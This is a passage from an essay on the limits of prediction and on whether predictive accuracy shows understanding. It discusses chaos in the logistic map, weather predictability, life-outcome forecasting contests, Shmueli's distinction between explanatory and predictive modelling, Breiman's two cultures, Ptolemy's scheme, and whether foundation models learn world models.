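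More often, the relevant fact exists but the forecaster hasn't measured it. Astronomers mispredicted Uranus's orbit because they didn't know about Neptune, though they had the right law of gravitation. A forecaster who understood the laws perfectly would know which quantities to measure, but she would still have to measure them.

A disturbance from outside the system is harder to forecast, because it may not have happened yet when a forecaster makes her prediction. Tidal theory lets us calculate high water at London Bridge years ahead, but a storm in the North Sea can add a metre or two. Someone who understood perfectly how the sea responds to the Moon, the Sun and the wind could work out what a given storm would do, but she still wouldn't know that one was coming. If she added the atmosphere to her calculations, she would have to forecast the weather as well.

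People can also make a forecast false by reacting to it. Suppose that 900 commuters choose between a motorway and an old road, and that if a forecaster announces that N of them will take the motorway, 900 − N/2 actually do. If she announces 800, only 500 take it. If she knows how they react, she can look for a number that comes true when she announces it, which here is 600. But suppose instead that all of them avoid the motorway if she announces more than 450, and all of them take it otherwise. Then every announcement is false. She still knows exactly what the commuters will do after any announcement, so she can predict their choices privately, but she can't announce a correct prediction to them.

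A forecaster who knows a system's laws and starting state may still not have time to calculate what follows from them. In 1950 scientists using the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour weather forecast. Faster computers have removed that obstacle for daily weather, but some systems may allow no shortcut. If the only way to find step 1,000 is to work through the 999 steps before it, the forecaster has to calculate faster than the system itself runs.

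The remaining cause, sensitivity to starting conditions, is the most surprising because it can arise without chance, outside interference or complicated laws.

### A one-line rule that nobody can forecast for long

The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The biologist Robert May made it famous in 1976 as a crude model of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible. The population grows fast when it is small and crashes when it gets too crowded. If x is 0.3 this year, it will be 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 next year and 4 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.54, the year after. The rule involves no chance and fully determines how x changes.

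Suppose an ecologist measures the population as 0.3 when it is really 0.300001. After ten steps, her forecast and the actual population are both about 0.043. After twenty steps, her forecast is 0.94 and the actual population is 0.03.

To see why, write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Errors in x also double on average, although a single step may more than double an error or shrink it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰, or about a million, so an error of one in a million grows as large as the whole range of x. The ecologist would have to measure the population about a thousand times more precisely to forecast ten steps further, and to about thirty decimal places to forecast a hundred steps.

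She can still say a great deal about the population at step 100. From almost any starting point, repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly around the circle in the long run. Since x = (1 − cos 2θ)/2, and the cosine averages 0 while its square averages 1/2, the mean of x is 1/2 and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The even spread of angles also makes values near the mean the least common. The population spends about a fifth of its years below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9, but only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55.

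She also knows when to stop using the rule to forecast. She should use it for the first dozen steps or so, but well past the twentieth she should guess the average, 1/2, every time. That gives an average squared error of 1/8 and an R² of 0. If she kept using the rule, which is the exact law of the system, her forecast and the true value would be unrelated, each with a variance of 1/8. Her average squared error would then be 1/4, and her R² would be 1 − (1/4)/(1/8) = −1.

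We can also use the rule to work out the effects of a change. The 4 in the rule represents how fast the animals breed. If a food shortage cut it to 2.8, the population would settle at about 0.64 (1 − 1/2.8), the value that the new rule leaves unchanged, and would be easy to forecast. If the shortage cut it only to 3.2, the population would alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80.

Some of these successes are better evidence than others that the ecologist understands the population. Someone who didn't know the rule could calculate the mean and variance from a long enough record, and could learn by trial how far ahead past patterns help with prediction. But nobody could find the effect of a food shortage in a record that contains none, whereas the ecologist can work it out from the rule. She could also have told us in advance that her forecasts would fail after about twenty steps. Someone who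 understood the system would expect the failure at step 25, so it is no evidence against her understanding.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the logistic map, where halving the starting error always adds one more step to the forecast, so careful enough measurement allows a forecast of any length. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts have a limit that better measurement can't remove, because small swirls of air change faster than large ones and errors about the small ones spread to the large. Suppose a forecaster's measurements are good for eight days, measuring swirls half as big adds four days, halving them again adds two, and so on. She can never forecast more than 16 days ahead, however finely she measures.

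The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from their finding that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out too much to estimate the limit. More complete models have raised the estimate only modestly. In 2019 one team calculated that cutting errors in the starting state tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days, and others have put the limit at about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

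Vonich and Hakim tested the limit of weather prediction with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to calculate the state six hours ahead. Running it repeatedly produces a longer forecast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly and repeated the process many times. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average and never by less than 77 per cent. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful, by the usual standard, for 27.5 days and were detectably better than nothing for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere.

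Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because Vonich and Hakim needed the following month's weather to find the right starting state. They claim only that such a state exists. If errors about small swirls destroyed all useful information in two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month.

The adjustments may have mostly made up for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim ran a different machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted starting states, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They conclude that the adjustments corrected both measurement error and model error. It is less likely that the search just found numbers that steered GraphCast to the known answer, because on average the adjustments strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which independent evidence suggests the weather records understate.

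More seriously, GraphCast may be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's argument. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors on which the limit depends, which they attribute to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they trained models on a simplified atmosphere that included these motions, the growth appeared and the forecasts became about seven times worse. Vonich and Hakim also found that GraphCast lacks this growth, but they suggest that small errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists have assumed. Their case is stronger because they checked the forecasts against real weather rather than another simulation. But the evidence that the limit is much longer than two weeks will remain indirect until someone finds a good starting state without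 already knowing the weather that follows.

### How well anyone can predict a child's life

Meteorologists know the physical laws behind the weather, but social scientists have nothing comparable, and one large contest showed how much harder prediction is for them. The contest used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000 and overrepresents children of unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and by 2020 they had published more than 750 articles using it.

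Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran the contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* before outside researchers had seen the age-15 data. They gave contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and six outcomes at age 15 for half the families. Contestants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half: the child's grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. This was easier than real forecasting, because contestants could learn from children who had already reached 15. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

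*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best predictions were poor, with a highest R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for job training and 0.03 for job loss. The organisers had asked an expert to choose four variables for a simple regression: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The winning entries were only somewhat better than this regression, which beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than the best of them was to the truth. Every team predicted badly for a few of the families, so it's hard to blame any particular method.

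To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. They divide the expected squared error of any forecast into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[V(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

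Suppose two children have identical survey records, but one has a grade point average of 3.5 and the other 2.5, on a scale from 1 to 4. The best forecast a model can make from those records is 3.0 for both, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Lundberg and colleagues call this the irreducible error, because no method could remove it without more information. If the model predicts 2.8 instead, the average squared error rises to 0.29, and they call the extra 0.04 the learning error.

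The interviews suggested where irreducible error comes from. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for Bella (a pseudonym), who got 1.50. Her father had died after the last survey that the contestants could use, her mother had become depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles was predicted to get 3.15 but got 1.75 because, in the one term that counted, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Lola got 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble, which the survey did not record. Hennessey was predicted to get 2.71 but got 1.25. At age 9, she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so it put her in the same category as children with much milder problems.

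People who know how a story ended can usually find something in it that explains the ending, and other children lose a father without their grades collapsing. So the interviews show how such errors can arise, but not how much each cause contributes to the total error. They also did not identify a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. Each new variable can reduce the irreducible error, but it also makes it harder to learn from a few thousand families how the variables relate to the outcome. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

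Researchers have since tried to predict more outcomes, with more data and newer AI. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married (R² of 0.63) and the child's height (0.62). But a regression using only the child's sex and height ranking at age 9 predicted height just as well as the chosen model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and left open whether the newest AI models would do better.

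A contest in the Netherlands did include newer models. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about 6 million. They scored the entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model identifies more of the births that happen and predicts fewer that don't. On the registers, a language model trained on life histories written as text scored 0.57, as did a similar type of network trained on sequences of life events. An older method based on decision trees scored 0.59.

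The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of its advantage came from births being more common in the survey sample, but it also beat the best register model when both made predictions for the same people. A formula that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64. Asking a thousand people about their plans therefore predicted births better than using detailed official records on millions.

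### Whether a ceiling is a fact about the world

Sara McLanahan, an organiser of the Fragile Families contest, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck matters greatly in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. If luck is the explanation, the forecasters have come close to a real limit on prediction, but if variables are missing, the limit reflects only what researchers have thought to measure.

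Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, accept that some prediction error may be pure chance, but argue that nobody can know which error is. They say we could identify it only after removing every other kind of error, and we can never be sure that we have. They also argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has, and information that seems out of reach today may be routinely available in a few decades.

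For the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Luck here means the chance of conceiving in a given month, of the pregnancy surviving, and of contraception failing. Even a forecaster who knew everything except the luck would have scored only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. That ceiling is well above the best score achieved, 0.76. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck. A medical test might measure some of those differences, which would raise the ceiling without any change in the population.

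Yan and Rahal seem right about lives, but their argument is weaker where a theory implies the ceiling. In the logistic map, a starting error of one in a million allows about 20 steps of useful prediction. This limit is a theorem about the rule, so no future computer will change it. The ceiling still depends on information, but we can calculate exactly how many more steps a smaller error allows. The half-life of iodine-131 sets a similar limit on forecasts about single atoms, provided that quantum theory is complete. The two-week limit for weather is less secure, because it depends on an account of how errors spread from small swirls to large ones, which Vonich and Hakim dispute. For children's lives there is no such theory, and the ceiling is the best score anyone has achieved so far. A long run of failures by capable people is some evidence of a real limit, but we would see the same failures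 if they had all lacked the same information.

### Whether a field that predicts this badly understands its subject

This makes it hard for social scientists to use the ecologist's excuse. She could derive the step at which her forecasts would fail and answer other questions about the population correctly. No one predicted from the 750 articles on the Fragile Families data that the best R² for grades would be 0.19. Four variables did almost as well as thousands that experts had chosen as important. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that social scientists understand child development quite poorly if we measure understanding by the ability to predict.

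They also suggest another reading of the result, that understanding can come from describing groups and estimating causes without predicting individuals. Suppose that a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.2 points, that researchers assign half of 4,000 children to it at random, and that grades have a variance of 0.5. Knowing who had a tutor accounts for only 0.01 of that variance, so R² is 0.02. Yet the researchers would easily detect the effect, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.05 between two groups of 2,000. They would know what the programme does and could predict its effect on the next 2,000 children, but they would still predict any one child's grades very poorly.

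So a low R² for individuals neither refutes nor supports claims about averages or causes. A social scientist who claims to know that tutoring works needs the experiment, and if the field also failed at experiments and group averages, it would have no defence left. The reply also doesn't cover a claim to know why Bella's grades collapsed when another bereaved child's did not. Explaining that difference, like explaining why one patient develops paresis and another doesn't, takes knowledge that would also improve forecasts about individuals.

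Salganik and colleagues offer a third possibility, that what social scientists believe is correct but incomplete because they have no theory of why lives are hard to predict. Lundberg and colleagues have begun to supply a testable one. If events between the last survey and the outcome cause much of the prediction error, forecasts should improve sharply as the gap between the two gets shorter. If small accidents like Charles's term in the basement matter, scores that combine many answers should be easier to predict than single answers, because some of the accidents will cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues found this, with a median R² of 0.06 for combined scores and 0.02 for the rest. They have not yet varied the gap, which was six years for every outcome they studied.

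## Why the truer statistical model can predict worse

In the Fragile Families contest, a regression on four variables predicted better than many entries that could draw on thousands. A child's grades surely depend on more than four things, so a model that includes more of them should describe the causes better. But a researcher has to estimate the strength of every cause from a few thousand families, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the extra causes improve it. A theory can therefore identify the right causes and still predict less accurately than a simpler one.

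### Modelling to explain and modelling to predict

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes two uses of statistical models that researchers often confuse. In explanatory modelling, they use data to test a causal theory. In predictive modelling, they fit a formula or an algorithm to data to predict new cases. In one of her examples, economists studied 461 coin auctions on eBay to learn what determines the final price. They fitted an equation with the coin's book value, the minimum bid, the length of the auction, the seller's ratings and whether the seller had set a secret reserve price, and they concluded that longer auctions raise the price. Someone who wanted to forecast the price of a particular coin would work differently in four ways.

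The economists need the variables in their equation to cause the price, whereas a forecaster needs only variables that correlate with it. The economists left out the number of bidders, although it probably affects the price, because the other variables influence how many people bid. A forecaster watching an auction in progress would use the number of bids so far, regardless of what determines it.

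The economists also take the form of their equation from theory. They keep a variable the theory calls for even if they can't distinguish its estimated effect from zero. A forecaster chooses the formula based on the data and may not mind if nobody can interpret it. Shmueli traces much of the difference to measurement. Theories are about things like trust, or the attractiveness of a listing, and researchers have only rough stand-ins for these, so the best formula for the stand-ins may not look like the theory's formula.

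The economists study auctions that have already ended, but a forecaster can use only what she knows when she makes the forecast. For example, the barrel a wine was aged in helps explain why it turned out well, but it can't help someone predict the wine's quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

Finally, the economists want their equation to match the theory as closely as possible, while a forecaster will accept an equation she knows to be wrong if its total error is smaller. Shmueli calls this the contrast between bias and variance, and it is why a truer model can predict worse.

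Some researchers assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Of the 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction, only seven had built or tested predictions properly. A common mistake is to treat R² on the data used to fit the model as evidence that it predicts well. A regression with as many coefficients as observations will normally have an R² of 1 on those data, even if its variables are random numbers.

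### Three sources of prediction error

Suppose that an outcome is Y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the true average outcome for cases with measurements x, and ε is noise that averages zero and has variance σ². A researcher fits a formula, f̂, to a sample. A different sample would have given her a slightly different formula, so f̂(x) varies from sample to sample around its own average, E[f̂(x)]. Her error on a new case is the sum of three parts:

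Y − f̂(x) = ε + (f(x) − E[f̂(x)]) + (E[f̂(x)] − f̂(x))

Squaring this gives the square of each part and some cross-products. The cross-products average zero, because the noise in the new case has nothing to do with the old sample, the middle part is a fixed number, and the last part averages zero by definition. That leaves

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + E[(f̂(x) − E[f̂(x)])²]

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the estimation variance. The noise, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, would remain even if the researcher knew f exactly. Bias comes from using the wrong kind of formula, such as a straight line for a curved relationship or an equation that omits a cause, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove it. Estimation variance comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Lundberg and colleagues' learning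 error is the sum of the bias and variance terms. If a model predicts a grade average of 2.8 when the best forecast is 3.0, its formula may be wrong, or the researcher may have had an unlucky sample.

A researcher testing a theory tries above all to avoid bias, but a forecaster tries to minimize the sum of squared bias and variance. The forecaster will therefore accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

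### When leaving out a real cause helps

An appendix to Shmueli's paper gives the conditions under which this trade improves prediction. Suppose the true model is Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, where x₁ and x₂ both cause the outcome Y, β₂ is 1, and the noise ε has variance 25. The two predictors are uncorrelated, and each has squares that sum to the sample size n, so a typical value of either is about 1. The second cause therefore moves the outcome by about 1, while noise moves it by about 5.

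One researcher uses the true model and estimates both coefficients. Another drops x₂, which amounts to assuming that β₂ is zero. Her assumption is off by 1, so its squared error is 1. The first researcher's estimate of β₂ has a variance of σ²/Σx₂², or 25/n. With 20 observations that is 1.25, so on average her estimate is further from the truth than zero is. If the noise follows a bell curve, her estimate will even have the wrong sign nearly one time in five. Both researchers also have to estimate β₁, which adds another 25/n to the error of each. For new cases with the same spread of x₁ and x₂, the expected squared errors are:

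| Observations | Model | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | True (x₁ and x₂) | 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 20 | False (x₁ only) | 25 | 1 | 1.25 | 27.25 |
| 50 | True (x₁ and x₂) | 25 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| 50 | False (x₁ only) | 25 | 1 | 0.5 | 26.5 |

The false model wins with 20 observations and loses with 50, and the two tie at 25. For a single omitted predictor, Shmueli's condition for the false model to win is

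σ² > β₂² × Σx₂² × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two predictors. In the example r is zero and the condition is simply 25 > n. Dropping a real cause therefore helps when the data are noisy, when the cause has a small effect, when it varies little, when the sample is small, and when the cause is closely correlated with a predictor that stays in. If r were 0.8, the right-hand side with 50 observations would be 50 × 0.36 = 18, and the false model would win again, because x₁ can stand in for most of x₂.

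Shmueli ends with Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 conclusion that "a parsimonious but less true model can have a higher predictive validity". They warned researchers not to infer that the better predictor is the truer model.

This result doesn't contradict Hempel's claim, which was about someone who has the true laws in full, including the numbers in them. Anyone who knew the values of β₁ and β₂ would have an expected error of 25, which no false model could beat. The "true" model in the example has the right form, but 20 observations are usually too few to estimate the effect of x₂ well. The false model's advantage is also small, less than 1 per cent of the total error, and it disappears as data accumulate. The result therefore can't explain why a theory loses badly to a rival, or loses on a large sample.

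Forecasters can often do better than either researcher by moving an estimate partway to zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the first researcher multiplied her estimate of β₂ by 0.44, its expected squared error would fall to 0.56, compared with 1.25 for the full estimate and 1 for zero. The best multiplier depends on β₂, which she doesn't know, but she can look for a good one by trying several on held-out data. Shmueli classes shrinkage as very useful for prediction but not for explanation, because it deliberately biases the coefficients.

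She also describes a case in which adding real causes did not improve predictions. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. A team from AT&T's research laboratory, later part of the winning group, tried adding information about each film, such as its actors and director. The team thought these details explained some of the customers' behaviour, but adding them did not make a well-tuned model more accurate. The result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to who is in a film, because past ratings probably already contained most of that information.

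### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

When most of the error is noise, we can learn little about a theory from its raw accuracy unless we know how accurate it could have been. Shmueli suggests using predictive models as a benchmark, since they tend to predict better than explanatory models and so give some idea of how predictable an outcome is. If a theory falls far short of the benchmark, there is a lot left to discover, but if it comes close, she thinks our understanding may have little room to improve. That last claim seems too generous to theories. In another of her examples, sailors navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong, and they still had a great deal to understand about the planets.

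Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned the idea of a benchmark into a number:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

Suppose that guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 100, that a theory gives 64, and that no rule using the same variables could do better than 60. The theory's R² is 0.36 and the highest possible R² with these variables is 0.40, so the theory's completeness is 36/40, or 90 per cent. A better theory using the same variables could remove at most 4 more points of error, and reducing the error below 60 would require measuring new variables.

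They applied the measure to an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, by naming the smallest sure payment they would prefer to the lottery. The naive rule, which values a lottery at its average payout, has an error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people weight each prize's worth to them by its probability, has an error of 99.67 and is only 11 per cent complete. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to distort probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. Its error is 67.38, and the best achievable error is about 65.58, so it is 95 per cent complete. Most of its remaining error comes from students valuing the same lottery differently, which no rule based only on the lottery can predict.

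In another experiment, hundreds of people made up strings of eight coin flips that were meant to look random, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of one half has a mean squared error of 0.25, and the best achievable error is 0.2441, so even a perfect theory would have an R² of only about 0.02. Fudenberg and colleagues tested two theories, and both did poorly even relative to this low ceiling. The better one achieved only 14 per cent of the possible reduction in error. A rule that used only the number of heads so far achieved 59 per cent, which shows that the theories were missing a simple regularity in people's behaviour.

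Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table. The table holds the average answer for each lottery in nine tenths of the data, and they use these averages to predict the other tenth. They repeat this until they have predicted every tenth. With nearly 180 answers per lottery, the averages are reliable. The table is 100 per cent complete by definition, but like the imaginary LOOK-UP program, it cannot predict answers for a lottery that nobody has tried. So completeness measures how much of the predictable pattern a theory reproduces, and a model can score perfectly without containing any theory.

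A lookup table gives a poor estimate of the best achievable error when data are scarce. With a tenth of the coin-flip data, the table's error rose to 0.2592, which is worse than always saying one half. A milder shortage is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed, making the best achievable error look larger than it is and the theory look more complete than it is. Outside the laboratory, few cases share the same measurements, so a lookup table is usually useless. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that researchers then use the score of a flexible machine-learning algorithm instead. But the algorithm may also fall short of the best achievable score, so it can show that a theory has missed something but not that the theory is complete.

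The ceiling also depends on which variables researchers have measured. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the table's error on other lotteries fell from 66 to about 55. The students were the same, which supports Yan and Rahal's argument that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has. Completeness depends on which cases researchers choose, too. One theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68 per cent complete for one set of games and 97 per cent complete for another, in which one move was clearly better than the rest.

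A high score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Liang describes a test in which researchers generated random patterns of answers to two-outcome lotteries and fitted prospect theory to them. Prospect theory scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 means a theory can fit every pattern and 1 means it does no better than a simple baseline. Its 95 per cent completeness is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

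Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, separates what a theory predicts on its own from what fitting adds. She returned to the Zurich experiment but took each theory's coefficients from the range that earlier research had found plausible, without adjusting them to the students' answers. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility theory kept 85 per cent of its much smaller score. A third theory, which gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3 per cent, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting. Douglas would call that success accommodation, since the theory matched the answers only after it was fitted to them.

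### Whether accuracy is the measure of a model

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, had gone further and argued that predictive accuracy is the best evidence of how well any model represents nature. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs, and he divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger, which he estimated at 98 per cent of the profession, assumes a formula for what happens inside the box, estimates its coefficients and draws conclusions from them. The smaller, to which Breiman belonged, treats the inside as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts the outputs. He objected that the larger culture's conclusions are about the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula imitates it badly.

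He also thought the usual checks rarely catch a bad formula. In a seven-variable problem he simulated, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Many formulas can also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the regressions have almost the same error but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

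Breiman's main example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Someone who predicts that every patient will survive is wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, the standard medical method for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time on patients Breiman had held back from the fitting. The 7th and 11th of the 19 variables came out as the most important, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, an algorithm in which many decision trees vote, was wrong only 12.3 per cent of the time. Its most important variables were the 12th and 17th, and using either one alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent. A doctor who looked only at the regression's coefficients would have been misled about which variables mattered most.

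The sample is small, and the gap between the two methods is about eight patients. The 12th and 17th variables were so closely correlated that either could replace the other. The forest's accuracy is good evidence that these variables help predict who will die, but not that changing either would save anyone.

Shmueli's example, in which the less true model is the more accurate one, seems to conflict with Breiman's position. But her false model predicts only slightly better, on a small sample, by leaving out something that hardly matters. When an algorithm predicts much better than a theory using the same variables, the theory has almost certainly missed a regularity, which researchers can then look for. Liang describes economists who did this with a theory of how people play unfamiliar games. They examined the games in which an algorithm predicted the players' moves and the theory did not,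 and noticed that people in these games were avoiding risk. After they added risk aversion to the theory, it predicted as well as the algorithm. Breiman had recommended working in this order, first achieving accuracy and then trying to understand it.

### Predicting under changed conditions

In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in flood warnings a few hours ahead. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. No record of past patients answers that directly, and Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. In another reply, Bradley Efron wrote that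 the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses, but that the point of science is to open black boxes.

Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores for lenders, raised a practical version of Cox's objection: a test sample is usually drawn at random from today's population, but a lender needs predictions about a future one. For this reason, his company rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months. But he also had evidence for Breiman's view. He once fitted a regression with 162 coefficients, only one of which was statistically significant, so by textbook standards he should have dropped most of them. The full regression slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections, and it beat a smaller model on samples taken one, two and three years later. Evidently a model can keep predicting well through some change in the population even if no one can say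 what its parts mean.

Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, want researchers to combine explanation with prediction. They classify research by how much it focuses on identifying causal effects and how much it tests its predictions of outcomes. An experiment on tutoring might do only the first, and a forecasting contest only the second. In what they call integrative modelling, a researcher uses a causal explanation to predict outcomes under conditions that differ from those in her data, then tests the predictions. For example, someone who has found that tutoring raises grades by 0.2 points on average would have to predict pupils' grades in another town, or after twice as many lessons. This is more demanding than estimating an average effect, because she has to predict how large the outcomes will be, and more demanding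 than an ordinary forecasting contest, because correlations that held in the old data may not hold in the new.

Liang reports an experiment close to this proposal, on models of how people value risk. Economists fitted economic theories and black-box algorithms to data from one setting and used them to predict behaviour in another. The algorithms predicted better within a single setting but worse across settings. The theories had the advantage when the new setting contained different lotteries from the old one, so that the models had to extrapolate. Another team studied programmes that pay people cash if they meet certain conditions, and found that economic models also gave better policy recommendations than black boxes in new settings. Liang thinks researchers need more evidence to say how widely this holds.

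## Accurate predictors that miss the underlying structure

High accuracy may be as poor a guide to understanding as low accuracy was for the ecologist, whose errors did not show that she misunderstood her population. If a model can be right almost every time without capturing what produces the outcomes, then we can't test its understanding by its accuracy on the questions it was built to answer.

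### Ptolemy's Moon and Deutsch's oracle

Around AD 150 the astronomer Ptolemy published a scheme for calculating where the Sun, Moon and planets would appear in the sky. In his scheme, a planet moves around a small circle whose centre moves around a larger one, and the Earth stands still near the middle. Ptolemy fitted the sizes and speeds of the circles to observations, and the predicted position of a planet was usually within a degree or two of its true place. Astronomers used the scheme for about 1,400 years, and the Sun-centred system that Copernicus published in 1543 did not at first predict much better.

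The scheme gives wrong answers to questions that Ptolemy did not fit it to answer. To get the Moon's direction right, he gave the Moon a path on which its distance varies between about 33 and 64 times the Earth's radius. A half moon should therefore sometimes look almost twice as wide as a full moon, but it never does. He also kept Venus always nearer to us than the Sun, so its face could never look even nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does.

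In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but never explains it. He argues that prediction is not the whole purpose of science and that we would still need theories, because the oracle only answers the questions we put to it. If we describe a spaceship and a planned test flight, it can tell us that the ship will explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion. To improve the design, we would have to understand how the ship works. He adds that we already have something like the oracle in the physical world, which gives the right result for any experiment we carry out.

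Even an engineer who could ask the oracle as often as she liked would need some idea of which changes are worth trying. She could submit a million designs and build the one that flies best, much as engineers already do with computer simulations, but a ship with 100 parts and ten options for each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs. If she looked for patterns in the oracle's answers to guide her search, she would be starting to build a theory.

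The oracle never makes a false prediction, so no test of prediction could reveal that it explains nothing. Ptolemy's scheme does make false predictions, about the Moon's apparent size. Someone who thinks accuracy is the right test can therefore reasonably reply that the scheme was never accurate enough, because a fair examiner would have asked about more than directions. But the examiner then has to know which other questions matter. This difficulty arises for every real predictor, because they are all more like Ptolemy's scheme than like the oracle.

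### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for questions that would show whether an AI model has learned a domain's underlying structure. Developers train a foundation model on a large body of data, usually to predict the next item in a sequence, and then adapt it to other tasks. They hope that it also acquires a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules by which they change. Vafa and colleagues compare this hope with the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but applied to nothing else. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and much more.

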